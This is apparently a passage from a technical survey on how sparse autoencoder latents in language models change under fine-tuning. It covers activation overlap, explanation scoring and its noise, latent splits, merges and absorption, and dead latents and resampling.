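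The overlap expected by chance also depends on how often the latents fire. Two unrelated latents that each fire on a share $p$ of tokens have an expected Jaccard overlap of about $p/(2 - p)$, which is 0.005 if they fire on 1% of tokens and 0.33 if they fire on half. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) used 10 million tokens to match each of 12,288 SAE latents for Mamba, a state space model, with the most similar latent for a Pythia model, a transformer. The best overlaps ranged from 0.234 to 0.411. The study called those above 0.35 aligned, but it cautions that its boundaries are only descriptive because there is no baseline from random pairs. For a fine-tuned SAE, comparing each old latent with random new latents of similar frequency would provide this baseline.

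### Firing patterns and decoder vectors in changing models

A latent's firing pattern and its decoder vector may not settle at the same time. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Features have life history. And we should care*, using seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, from the random initial weights to the finished models. They trained a separate TopK SAE for each checkpoint at each of four layers, so the latents had no common index. To match latents between neighbouring checkpoints, they correlated activations on 20,000 tokens, paired the latents with the Hungarian algorithm, and accepted pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5.

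They focused on latents that remained stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after the random start. There were 51 of these "persistent carriers" in the smaller model and 49 in the larger. By step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, the carriers' activations already correlated strongly with their final activations, but their decoder vectors still had almost nothing in common with the final ones. The decoder vectors moved toward their final values over the rest of training.

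To test whether this later movement mattered, the researchers took the SAEs for the finished models and replaced only the carriers' decoder vectors with those from step 1,000. When the language model ran on the resulting reconstructions, its loss rose by 0.96 nats for Pythia-160M and 0.61 for Pythia-410M. (A rise of 0.96 nats cuts the probability of the correct next token to 38% of its previous value, on geometric average.) Restoring the old decoder vectors was no better than removing the carriers altogether, which raised the loss by 0.90 and 0.52 nats. Restoring only the old encoder rows raised it less, by 0.58 and 0.44 nats.

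This is indirect evidence about a fine-tuned SAE, because the researchers trained each SAE independently. The language model also changed, and that alone could have made the old decoder vectors wrong. Selection may also partly explain the contrast between early firing patterns and late decoder vectors, because the researchers chose the carriers for their stable firing but didn't require stable decoder vectors.

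The carriers are also atypical latents. The study counted a latent as alive only if it fired on at least 0.5% of the tokens, and only about 1% of latents in the final Pythia-160M SAEs did. Labels were uncertain for 19 of the 51 carriers, many of which responded to encoding errors and fragments of characters. Removing those 19 raised the loss by 0.91 nats, compared with only 0.001 for the other 32. We may therefore learn little from the decoder test about the kind of latent that people label and steer with.

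Stecher and colleagues predict, but did not test, that fine-tuning a language model will rotate decoder vectors but preserve what the carriers respond to. The toy latent with separate encoder and decoder weights behaves similarly even though the model is fixed, but most real latents may not.

When only the SAE changes, a latent's early firing predicts its later firing less well. In *Feature Lottery?*, Yang (2026) trained SAEs on one layer of a frozen Pythia-160M and measured each latent's purity, meaning how far its firing concentrated on a single part of speech, such as verbs. Purity after 5% of the training steps had a rank correlation of 0.41 with purity at the end. Latents in the top tenth for early purity ended with an average purity of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the bottom tenth. These SAEs started from random weights, so their latents probably moved more than those of a trained SAE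 would. Purity also misses some changes in meaning, since a latent can switch from verbs to nouns while its purity stays the same.

Horn and Elliott (2024), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, study a case closer to continued training on domain text. They trained a one-layer language model on English and Python, then fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on simple children's stories. Each model had its own SAE. They counted a latent as persisting if some latent in the fine-tuned model's SAE had a correlation above 0.8 with it on 3 million tokens of text.

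Of the roughly 16,000 latents in the base model's SAE, only 959 (about 6%) persisted into either fine-tuned model. One of them fired on variable assignments. Its counterparts in the two fine-tuned models, and in a third model merged from them, had an average correlation of 0.85 with each other. Another latent, which fired on exception handling in Python, had no counterpart in the Lua model with a correlation above 0.41. The closest candidate also responded to exceptions, but it was seven times more active on other tokens.

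The training text for the Lua model's SAE still included Python, so a lack of Python examples doesn't explain the loss. But the study doesn't report training a second SAE on the same base model from another random start. SAEs trained from different random starts differ even when everything else is the same, so we can't tell how much of the 94% loss comes from the change in the language model. The survival rate also isn't comparable with Stecher and colleagues', because the cutoff of 0.8 is much stricter than their 0.5.

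### How a language model writes and tests an explanation

Activation overlap shows that a latent has changed, but checking whether its label is still right requires testing the explanation. Paulo and colleagues describe a typical procedure. They run the SAE over 10 million tokens and pick 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which the latent fires. They give these snippets to a language model, with the firing tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and the model writes a short description of the common pattern. They then use another prompt to test the description on different snippets.

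In *detection*, the scoring model receives the explanation and a set of whole snippets, and predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in each one. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each snippet are marked, and the model predicts whether the latent fires on the marked tokens. If a latent fires only on "bond" in the financial sense, the explanation "the word 'bond'" could score well in fuzzing but worse in detection, because it identifies the right token but leaves out the context. *Simulation*, an older test that takes more compute, has the model predict the activation on every token and correlates the predictions with the real values.

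To check whether these scores agree with human judgment, Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 explanations on 700 snippets. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

The choice of examples greatly affects a latent's explanation. Explanations written only from the examples that activate it most strongly are specific and fit similar examples well, but they fit weaker activations much less well. Sampling examples from the whole range of activation strengths produces explanations that cover more of the latent's activations, though they are sometimes too broad to be useful.

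After fine-tuning, this weakness can hide a change completely. The latent in the toy table that gained four weak firings has the same top examples as before, so an explainer that receives only those examples has no basis for a different explanation. The same is true of the textbook experiment, where the strongest examples hardly changed. To catch such changes, the explainer needs examples from every level of strength, in equal numbers from each tenth of the activations, as in Paulo and colleagues' tests.

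### Old explanation or new explanation?

To check a latent's label after fine-tuning, one can score the old explanation on the new latent's activations, or write a new explanation and compare it with the old one.

Scoring a latent against its old explanation is a way to check whether the existing label still works, but a standard detection test can easily miss passages where the latent has stopped firing. Suppose a latent labeled "lending" stops firing on half of the passages about lending. Its score hardly drops, because the passages where it still fires fit the label, and randomly chosen passages where it doesn't fire are rarely about lending. Paulo and colleagues note that the selection of non-activating examples needs more work. For a fine-tuned SAE, the test should include passages on which the old latent fired and the new one does not.

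Comparing the texts of two explanations is less reliable. The same pattern can be described in many ways, so different wording may not indicate any change. Similar wording can also be misleading. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the whole procedure under many conditions and found that explanations of the same latent remained similarly worded even when their scores varied substantially.

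A better use of the new explanation is to score it and the old one on both versions of the latent. If all four scores are about 0.8, the two explanations describe the same pattern. If each explanation scores 0.8 on its own version and 0.6 on the other, the latent has changed. If the new explanation scores well on both versions but the old one scores well only on the old version, the latent has probably become broader.

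Neither approach checks what the latent does to the model's output. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a latent that makes the model write words associated with reputation, but has no simple pattern in its inputs. Its detection score is 0.6, and guessing would score 0.5 if half of the snippets activate the latent. For such cases they propose intervention scoring. The language model generates text with and without the latent's effect added, and the score is higher if the explanation is easier to predict from the text generated with the effect. If a latent's decoder vector changes direction but the latent still fires on the same tokens, its detection and fuzzing scores won't change, but its intervention score should.

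### How much explanations vary without any fine-tuning

Van der Ben and colleagues measured the noise in explanation scores for SAEs on Pythia-160M and a larger model, Apertus-8B, using about 250 latents per experiment. Their main statistic is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

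A value of 1 means that repeated runs give each latent the same score, and 0 means that the scores don't distinguish one latent from another.

| What varies between runs | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Fuzzing, Pythia | Fuzzing, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Body of text | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Model that writes the explanation | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
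| Paraphrase of the explanation | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Detection is fairly robust to wording but not to the choice of examples. Fuzzing is unreliable throughout, even though it agreed best with human raters. Low values for different bodies of text are partly justified, since a latent can behave differently on Wikipedia and on computer code, but scores were also unstable between two general web collections.

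The intraclass correlation (ICC) is a relative measure, so it would be low even with little noise if all latents had nearly the same true score. Detecting a change in one latent after fine-tuning depends on the noise in the difference between its two scores. With an ICC of 0.18, the difference between two runs on an unchanged latent has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2(1 - 0.18)} = 1.28$, in units of the spread of scores among latents. A single latent's detection score would have to change by 2.5 of these units to be significant at the 5% level. Averaging 20 draws for each version of the latent would reduce this threshold to about 0.6. An average change of 0.08 over 1,000 latents would be significant even with one draw each, so it is much easier to show that labels have become worse overall than to identify which labels have become worse.

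Most of this noise can be avoided when the language model is fixed. In detection, the scorer's prediction depends only on the explanation and the snippet, so a single set of predictions from the old explanation can be compared with the actual firing of both versions of the latent. The test set can combine snippets on which at least one version fires with some on which neither does. The two scores can then differ only because of snippets on which only one version fires. If there are 40 such snippets and the predictions match the old version on 32 and the new version on 8, the explanation clearly fits the new version less well than the old one.

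Newly written explanations don't have this advantage and need a control with an unchanged SAE. The researcher writes two explanations for each latent in the old SAE, from different examples, and counts how often the two appear to differ in meaning. Differences between the old and new SAEs' explanations are evidence of drift only if they occur more often than this. Stecher and colleagues ran a limited version of this check. They gave a second language model the same eight top tokens and output effects for 20 carriers but hid the labels, and it named the same concept for 18. The 10% disagreement (95% interval about 1% to 32%) probably underestimates the control rate, because both models received the same examples.

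The examples used to test an explanation should also be separate from those used to write it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a separate 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text for each. A latent that fires on 0.01% of tokens would fire only about 50 times in each set, so a test that needs 100 activating examples would exclude it. Van der Ben and colleagues lost 51% of the Apertus latents when they required exactly ten activating examples. An audit of labels can therefore exclude many rare latents, which will bias the overall result if they change differently from common ones.

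### When weights, activations and explanations disagree

Computing activation overlap for every latent takes one run of each SAE over the reference text. Detection is more expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model would cost about $590. It therefore makes sense to compute cosines and overlaps for all latents first, then test explanations for those that changed and for a random sample of the others.

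The table gives the likely reading of the main combinations. Overlap refers to generic text unless it says otherwise.

| Decoder cosine at the same index | Activations | Explanations | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High overlap | Old one still fits | The latent has kept its meaning. |
| Low | High overlap | Old one still fits | The decoder vector has turned. Monitoring still works, but steering may not. |
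| High | Keeps its old tokens and adds many new ones | Old one fits only the strongest examples | The latent has become broader, or its threshold is too low. Steering still works, but a monitor will raise false alarms. |
| High | Loses many old tokens and adds few | Old one seems to fit in a standard detection test | The latent has become narrower, its threshold is too high, or competitors displace it. A monitor will miss cases. |
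| High | Correlation near 1, but different strength | Old one still fits | The scale has changed. Classifiers and alarm levels need refitting. |
| High | High overlap | Old one fits poorly, and did so before fine-tuning | The label was wrong from the start. |
| High | High overlap | New one has different wording, but both score equally well | The difference comes from the explainer. |
| High | High overlap on generic text, low on domain text | Old one fits generic text only | The latent has acquired or lost inputs in the domain. It needs a separate label there. |
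| Low | Low overlap, but another index matches well | Old one fits the other index | The meaning has moved, and the label should move with it. |
| Low | Low overlap, with no good match elsewhere | Old one doesn't fit | The old meaning is gone, or several latents now share it. |

These readings are starting points, because several causes can produce the same combination. If a latent has lost many of its tokens, repeating the comparison with the threshold refitted on generic text will show whether the threshold was responsible. If it wasn't, the next step is to find which other latents now fire on the lost tokens.

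## Latents that split, merge or take over each other's inputs

After fine-tuning, a latent's old inputs may activate other latents instead. In a *split*, two or more new latents divide the inputs of one old latent. In a *merge*, one new latent responds to the inputs of two or more old ones. In *absorption*, a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some of the general latent's inputs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) gives the examples of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, and a number latent that stops firing on dates once a separate date latent exists.

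### Why training rewards absorption

Suppose that a general concept, lending, has the direction $g$ and a specific one, mortgages, has the direction $s$. The two directions have length one and are at right angles, and mortgages never come up without lending, so a mortgage token has the activation $g + s$. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, analyse SAEs in which a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

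| Latent | Encoder row | Decoder vector |
|---|---|---|
| General | $g - \delta s$ | $g$ |
| Specific | $s$ | $s + \delta g$ |

On a mortgage token, the general latent fires at $1 - \delta$ and the specific latent supplies the missing $\delta g$, so the reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. The average L1 penalty, however, is

$$p_{gs}(2 - \delta) + p_g$$

where $p_{gs}$ is the share of tokens with both concepts and $p_g$ the share with lending alone. Full absorption is cheapest, and the pressure toward it is proportional to $p_{gs}$. If mortgages come up on 0.01% of web tokens but 1% of tokens in a collection of loan contracts, fine-tuning on the contracts pushes toward absorption 100 times as hard.

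Exceptions hold absorption back. On a token with $s$ but not $g$, such as a figurative "mortgaging the future", the specific latent wrongly adds $\delta g$, at a cost of $\delta^2$ in squared error. If such tokens have the share $p_s$, the best value is

$$\delta = \frac{\lambda\, p_{gs}}{2\, p_s}$$

up to a maximum of 1. With $\lambda = 0.05$ and ten joint tokens for every exception, $\delta$ is 0.25. In contracts without any figurative mortgages, it is 1. A domain can therefore encourage absorption both by making a specific concept frequent and by removing the exceptions.

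Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs on artificial concepts. When the specific concept occurred only with the general one, the SAE learned full absorption. When 5% of the specific concept's occurrences were without the general one, the general latent still fired on inputs containing both, but at 0.67 instead of 1.00. That is far more absorption than the formula gives for their tiny L1 weight of 0.00003, so the formula predicts the direction of the effect but not its size.

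TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty to reduce, but each firing that absorption saves lets another latent fire. Chanin and colleagues tested a BatchTopK SAE with 12 concepts and $k = 2$. The concepts' frequencies add up to 2.14 per input, slightly more than the SAE could represent with one latent per concept. Absorption saves 0.24 firings per input, lowering the total to 1.90, and the SAE learned a clear absorption pattern. Firing another latent probably helps more on domain text, where an SAE trained on generic text leaves more unexplained.

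### Why training rewards merging

If the loan contracts never mention lending without mortgages, then at $\delta = 1$ the general latent never fires on the domain text, and the specific latent adds $g + s$ whenever it fires. The specific latent now represents lending and mortgages together, so absorption has ended in a merge. On generic text, it still fires on "mortgaging the future" and now also adds the lending direction $g$ to the reconstruction.

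One latent can also replace a larger family. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive when a shared direction is cheaper than separate latents for $k$ related concepts that are active together. (They call this absorption too, though by the definitions above it is a merge.) If every active latent costs $\lambda$ and the shared direction misses a part of length $\alpha$ for each concept, the boundary is

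$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

The boundary is the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ at which one firing plus the missed parts, $\lambda + k\alpha^2$, adds as much to the loss as $k$ separate firings, $k\lambda$. It is $2\alpha^2$ for two concepts and $1.11\alpha^2$ for ten, so merging lowers the loss at a smaller penalty when more related concepts occur together in the text. In 30 artificial settings, the formula predicted the observed transition to within 15%.

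Merging can reduce reconstruction error even without a sparsity penalty, if the SAE has too few latents. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging in *Feature Hedging*. They trained a single latent on two concepts, a general one and a specific one that accompanied it 20% of the time. The latent learned a mixture in which the specific part was about a quarter as large as the general part, because reconstructing both concepts imperfectly gave lower error than reconstructing one perfectly. A stronger L1 penalty didn't help.

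The best mixture depends on how often the concepts occur together. For a latent with tied weights and unit length, the angle $\theta$ between the latent and the general direction satisfies

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2q}{1 - q}$$

where $q$ is the share of the general concept's occurrences that include the specific one. With $q = 0.2$, the specific part is 0.24 times as large as the general part, which agrees with the experiment. If fine-tuning text raises $q$ to 0.8, the ratio becomes 0.88 and the latent's cosine with its old direction falls to 0.88. At $q = 1$ the two parts are equal.

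Training may never merge latents, even when the objective favours merging them. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes SAEs trained on artificial nested concepts in 165 settings. With standard minibatch training, none recovered the concepts separately or merged them. In a related test, doubling the number of updates made no difference. These SAEs were trained from scratch, whereas a fine-tuned SAE starts with latents that are already separate.

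### Why training rewards splitting, and what a split costs

A split can reduce the number of active latents by giving combinations of concepts their own latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes. Six latents can represent them all, but a blue square needs two active latents. With nine latents, one for each combination, it needs only one. If a domain used only three of the nine combinations, three latents would be enough, so text with a few fixed combinations needs few such latents.

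Splitting can also reduce reconstruction error. Suppose a latent with decoder direction (1, 0) fires on two kinds of acid, whose activations are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). It leaves a squared error of 0.36 on each. Two latents, one for each acid, leave no error, and still only one needs to fire per token.

The new latents need not correspond to meaningful subtypes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) finds that, on an artificial distribution, a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents has a lower combined loss than the best dictionary with two, for penalty weights up to about 7. The survey also describes a language model in which at least ten latents split a simple yes-or-no attribute between them, each firing on a small set of prompts with no obvious common meaning.

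Full fine-tuning doesn't add latents, so a split needs a latent that was previously doing something else. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as dividing $N$ latents among concepts. If concept $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and leaves a loss $L_i(n_i)$ when it gets $n_i$ latents, the best division minimises

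$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

In the example with the acids, the second latent lowers the loss by $0.36\,p$, where $p$ is the frequency of acids. If that latent used to reconstruct another concept of length one and frequency $q$, such as cricket scores, giving it up raises the loss by $q$. (This ignores the small difference in penalties.) When both frequencies are 0.1%, as they might be on generic text, the split raises the loss overall. When acids make up 2% of a chemistry corpus and cricket scores 0.001%, the split lowers the loss by 0.0072 and raises it by only 0.00001. The chemistry SAE therefore splits its acid latent, and its reconstruction error is higher when it is later used on generic text about cricket.

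Some concepts could take up many latents. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle, and the loss kept falling slightly as more latents divided the circle into smaller arcs. In a simulation with one very frequent concept of this kind, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million concepts. But when the points' distance from the centre also varied, extra latents soon stopped reducing the loss. The researchers leave open whether real SAEs have this problem.

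Their calculation assumes that training finds the best division, but gradient descent may not find it. The cricket latent, like the spare latent in the earlier toy example, can take over one of the acids only if it already fires on that acid or an auxiliary loss revives it.

### Splits and absorption in separately trained SAEs

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes for the same one-layer language model. The SAE with 512 latents had one that fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three: one fired mainly on letters, one mainly on digits, and one on strings that decoded to readable text. Some latents in the larger SAE also combined several from the smaller one, so the changes were not all simple splits.

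Leask and colleagues studied this more systematically with eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. They inserted single latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. The reconstruction improved if the latent supplied something the smaller SAE had missed, and got worse if it duplicated something already there. Latents tended to improve the reconstruction if their highest decoder cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, so the researchers call these *novel* latents and the others *reconstruction* latents. For two Gemma Scope SAEs the threshold was 0.4, which is further evidence that 0.7 doesn't apply to SAEs in general.

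Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest one. One of the novel latents fired on "make sure", and its cosine similarity to the closest latents in the smaller SAE was only about 0.3. The other 879, called reconstruction latents, represented roughly the same information as the smaller SAE's 768 latents. Some were parts of a split latent, and some resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, which suggests that they combined them. Between SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents were reconstruction latents. This doesn't rule out splits, because both acid latents in the example above have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the latent they replace and would count as reconstruction latents.

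Chanin and colleagues studied absorption using a task with known answers, naming the first letter of a word. In a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 appeared to fire on words that start with "s" (F1 of 0.81), but it did not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fired instead. Its decoder vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that direction. Switching off latent 1085 greatly reduced the model's preference for the right letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" part from its decoder vector.

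They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure counts a case only if the general latent does not activate at all and one other latent affects the answer much more than the rest, so it misses partial absorption and absorption by several latents together.

All these studies examine SAEs trained from scratch. They show that splits, combinations and absorption are common outcomes of SAE training, but they don't show how often fine-tuning turns one outcome into another.

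### Continued training with extra latents

*Feature Hedging* includes an experiment closer to fine-tuning, in which an existing SAE is trained further while the language model stays fixed. The researchers trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on 250 million tokens of the Pile, added 64 latents, and trained for another 250 million tokens. A control SAE continued on the same tokens without the extra latents. For the original latents, they measured how far the difference between the two SAEs' decoder vectors lay along the 64 new latents' directions, then subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions. The score was above zero at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and much higher in the narrower SAEs. Adding latents therefore changes what the old ones contribute.

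In one case, the researchers added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192. The new latent fired on references to CSS (style sheets) in web pages. Of all the old latents, number 3094 lost the largest component along the new latent's direction. It fires on "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use mainly to link style sheets. Latent 3094 seems to have been a merged latent that lost one of its parts to the new one, although the researchers identified both latents only from the examples that activated them most strongly. Because the training text was generic throughout and the SAE grew by one latent, the experiment can't show how often domain text causes such changes in an SAE of fixed size.

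*Towards Efficient Feature-Splitting*, an undated post on a personal website, tried to split latent 240 of a 512-latent SAE for a small one-layer model. This latent fired on hyphens in many contexts. The author trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on text that activated it above a cutoff. Six of eight runs produced separate latents for different uses of the hyphen, such as "multi-" and a hyphen after a number. Five runs started from the 512-latent SAE's weights. Three of these succeeded, including one that needed only 26 million tokens, while one produced two of the three intended latents and one failed. In runs that excluded latent 240's activation from the loss, it still fired more strongly on hyphens than any other latent at first, but others overtook it after a few batches.

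This is weak evidence about full fine-tuning. The wider SAEs had 3,584 extra latents available for the split. The only 512-latent SAE trained on filtered text did not show a split, and it started from random weights, so no run continued training the old SAE at its original size. The filter also kept about 72% of the data, so the hyphen latent could fire at most 1.4 times as often as before, while training on a specialised domain can change frequencies far more. The experiment also covers only one latent, and the author judged success from a few examples.

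### Recognising a split or a merge

Suppose an old latent fires on 1,000 reference tokens. After fine-tuning, latent A fires on 600 tokens and latent B fires on 400, with no tokens in common. The old latent fired on 570 of A's tokens and 380 of B's. The upper half of the table gives the overlaps of A and B with the old latent. The lower half gives the reverse case, in which old latents C and D, which fire on 600 and 400 tokens, merge into one latent that fires on 1,000.

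| Change | Pair | Jaccard | Old latent's tokens kept | New latent's tokens that are old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Old latent and A | 0.55 | 57% | 95% |
| Split | Old latent and B | 0.37 | 38% | 95% |
| Merge | C and new latent | 0.55 | 95% | 57% |
| Merge | D and new latent | 0.37 | 95% | 38% |

In the split, 95% of each new latent's tokens also belong to the old latent, and the two new latents together cover 95% of the old latent's tokens, although neither has a high Jaccard overlap with it. In the merge, the new latent keeps 95% of both old latents' tokens but no longer distinguishes between the two sets.

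One-to-one matching gives misleading results in both cases. For the split, it pairs the old latent with A and B with an unrelated latent, so B looks like a new discovery. Whether the old latent counts as a survivor depends on the cutoff. If all firings are equally strong and the reference text is long, the old latent's correlation with A is about 0.74, which is above Stecher and colleagues' cutoff of 0.5 but below Horn and Elliott's cutoff of 0.8. For the merge, one-to-one matching pairs C with the new latent and counts D as lost, although nearly all of D's tokens still activate the new latent.

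Nearest-neighbour matching works better when run in both directions. Searching from the new latents shows that A and B have the same old partner, and searching from the old latents shows that C and D have the same new one. Leask and colleagues link every pair of latents above their cosine cutoff, then swap each connected group between SAEs as a unit. The same swap could test a suspected split after fine-tuning, by removing the old latent from the old SAE, inserting A and B, and checking how much of the lost reconstruction quality returns.

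Another method adapts Chanin and colleagues' test for splitting, which adds latents to a classifier one at a time and counts a split when an additional latent raises F1 by more than 0.03. In the adapted test, the classifier can predict when the old latent fires. In the example, A alone predicts this with an F1 of 0.71, and "A or B" with an F1 of 0.95. The gain of 0.24 is much too large for B's contribution to be accidental.

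Containment, like Jaccard overlap, can be high by chance if the old latent fires often. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) note in *Tree SAE* that existing methods for finding general and specific latents rely on such coverage. They add a reconstruction condition to establish a closer link. The swap test adds a similar condition here.

One part of a split often keeps the old index. If A is the new latent 4,012, a comparison by index shows only that latent 4,012 has lost 430 of its 1,000 tokens, not that B now fires on 380 of them. Telling a split from absorption requires checking what B fired on before the continued training. If B fired elsewhere or not at all, it has taken over part of the old latent's inputs. If it already fired on those 380 tokens alongside latent 4,012, it has probably absorbed them.

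In Chanin and colleagues' analysis, full absorption leaves gaps in the general latent's activations and rotates the specific latent's decoder vector to a cosine of 0.71 with its old direction. The general latent's decoder vector and the specific latent's firing don't change. The rotation could be much smaller in a real SAE. If latent 1085 had started at right angles to "starts with S" and then acquired its cosine of 0.12 with that direction, its cosine with its old direction would still be 0.99. A check for absorption should therefore measure how much of each latent's decoder vector lies along the general latent's direction, multiplied by how strongly that latent fires.

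## Latents that fall silent, die or are reused

A latent stops firing when other latents take over all of its inputs. It is dead if it fires on neither the domain text nor generic text, so counting the latents that fine-tuning has killed requires testing on both. A latent for cricket scores never fires on chemistry papers, but if it still fires on newspapers, it is only silent on the domain text.

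### A test for silence and death

The test is to run the old and new SAEs on the same generic reference text, run the new one on domain text too, and record which latents fire at least once.

| Old SAE, generic text | New SAE, generic text | New SAE, domain text | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | Fires | Fires | The latent is in use on both kinds of text. |
| Fires | Fires | Never fires | It is silent on the domain text only. |
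| Fires | Never fires | Fires | It has lost its generic inputs and now serves the domain. |
| Fires | Never fires | Never fires | It died during fine-tuning. |
| Never fires | Fires | Either | It is new on generic text and needs a label. |
| Never fires | Never fires | Fires | It serves only the domain. Running the old SAE on domain text shows whether it always did. |
| Never fires | Never fires | Never fires | It was probably dead from the start. |

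The first two rows don't guarantee that a latent has kept its meaning, which takes the overlap measures described earlier.

If the old latent fired on $c$ of the reference tokens and the new one fires on none of them, the new latent could still fire on up to $1 - 0.05^{1/c}$ of all the inputs that activated the old one, at 95% confidence. This bound is 26% for ten tokens and 3% for a hundred.

Stecher and colleagues use a similar rule for successive checkpoints of a language model. On one fixed sample, a latent is "born" if it starts firing and matches no earlier latent, and it has "died" if it stops firing and matches no later one. A test for fine-tuning needs a much lower cutoff than their 0.5% of tokens, and a longer sample of text.

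Latents that the training code counts as dead can still fire occasionally, as they did in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which trains SAEs on artificial data. *Towards Monosemanticity* describes an "ultralow density cluster" of latents, which in one SAE fired on about one token in 10 million, while the main group fired on about one in 100,000. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues found almost none of the ultralow latents interpretable, so losing a thousand of them would matter little. A count of dead latents should therefore include how often they used to fire.

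L0 can't replace this test, because 10,000 latents that each fire on 0.01% of tokens add only 1 to it. The SAE that Koriagin and colleagues fine-tuned on UN debates gained 31 active latents per generic token, but it could also have lost tens of thousands of rare latents with little effect on L0. They don't report how many latents died or fell silent.

L0 also shows little about which latents an unmodified SAE uses in a new domain. Across seven foreign languages, their original SAE had an L0 between 48 and 58, close to its 50 on English web text, while its explained variance ranged from 0.348 on Japanese to 0.568 on Dutch. *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* does report a change in latent usage when a generic SAE is applied to CLIP, a model that links images and text, after a small adapter has tuned CLIP to a new domain. Usage, sparsity and reconstruction all got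 worse the more the domain differed from ordinary photographs, and retraining the SAE recovered much of the loss. This evidence is indirect because the adapter also changed the model.

### How a latent dies

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of dead latents. A latent is dead-by-ReLU if its pre-activation is negative on every input, and dead-by-TopK if its pre-activation is sometimes positive but never among the $k$ largest.

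They split the pre-activation of an untrained latent into a constant part and a part that varies with the input. Adding the biases of a trained SAE gives

$$z_i = \underbrace{b_i + w_i \cdot (\mu - b_{\text{dec}})}_{\text{constant}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{varies with the token}}$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation on generic text. Suppose the constant part is −3 and the varying part never exceeds 4, so the latent fires at 1 at most. If fine-tuning lowers the constant part by more than 1, the latent dies. A change in the shared decoder bias can do this to many latents at once, and those that only ever fired weakly die first.

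The encoder row can also change. A post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread suggests that ultralow density latents never learned a useful decoder direction, so the gradient pushed their activation down whenever they fired. The gradient could likewise push down the activation of a healthy generic latent that fires on chemistry tokens without helping to reconstruct them, and the latent might then stop firing on newspaper text too.

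A latent can die without any change to its own weights if the shared threshold rises above its strongest activation or, under TopK, if other latents fill the top k on every token. Competition can also harm living latents. In experiments by Simon and colleagues, the activations of living latents gradually fell, which allowed some latents that had died under TopK to become active again but pushed some of the living ones below zero.

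Bricken, Templeton and colleagues report that a high learning rate, small batches, many steps, and repeated passes over the same data seem to produce more dead latents. Repeated passes are a particular risk with a small domain corpus.

A latent's largest pre-activation on the generic reference text helps identify why it fell silent. If this value is positive but below the threshold, refitting the threshold may reactivate the latent. If it is negative, no non-negative threshold will reactivate the latent, and the encoder row or one of the biases must have changed.

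### Why a dead latent stays dead

Reconstruction error gives an inactive latent no gradient, so it can become active again only if something else changes. Simon and colleagues tested this on artificial activations with a large average component. Latents that were dead because of TopK revived within about 200,000 steps, as living latents weakened. Those that were dead because of ReLU revived only when the shared bias moved, and some were still dead after two million steps. When the researchers froze the bias, the ReLU-dead latents never revived.

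Domain fine-tuning adapts the bias and the competing latents to domain text, so a dead generic latent would become active again only by accident. If its own weights are unchanged, it still has its old meaning, and further training on generic text might reactivate it by moving the bias back. Methods that deliberately revive dead latents can erase that meaning, because they give the latent new weights.

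### Resampling and the auxiliary loss

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues revive dead latents by resampling, which replaces their weights:

1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find the latents that have not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. With their batches of 8,192 activation vectors, that is about 102 million vectors.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on a random set of 819,200 inputs.
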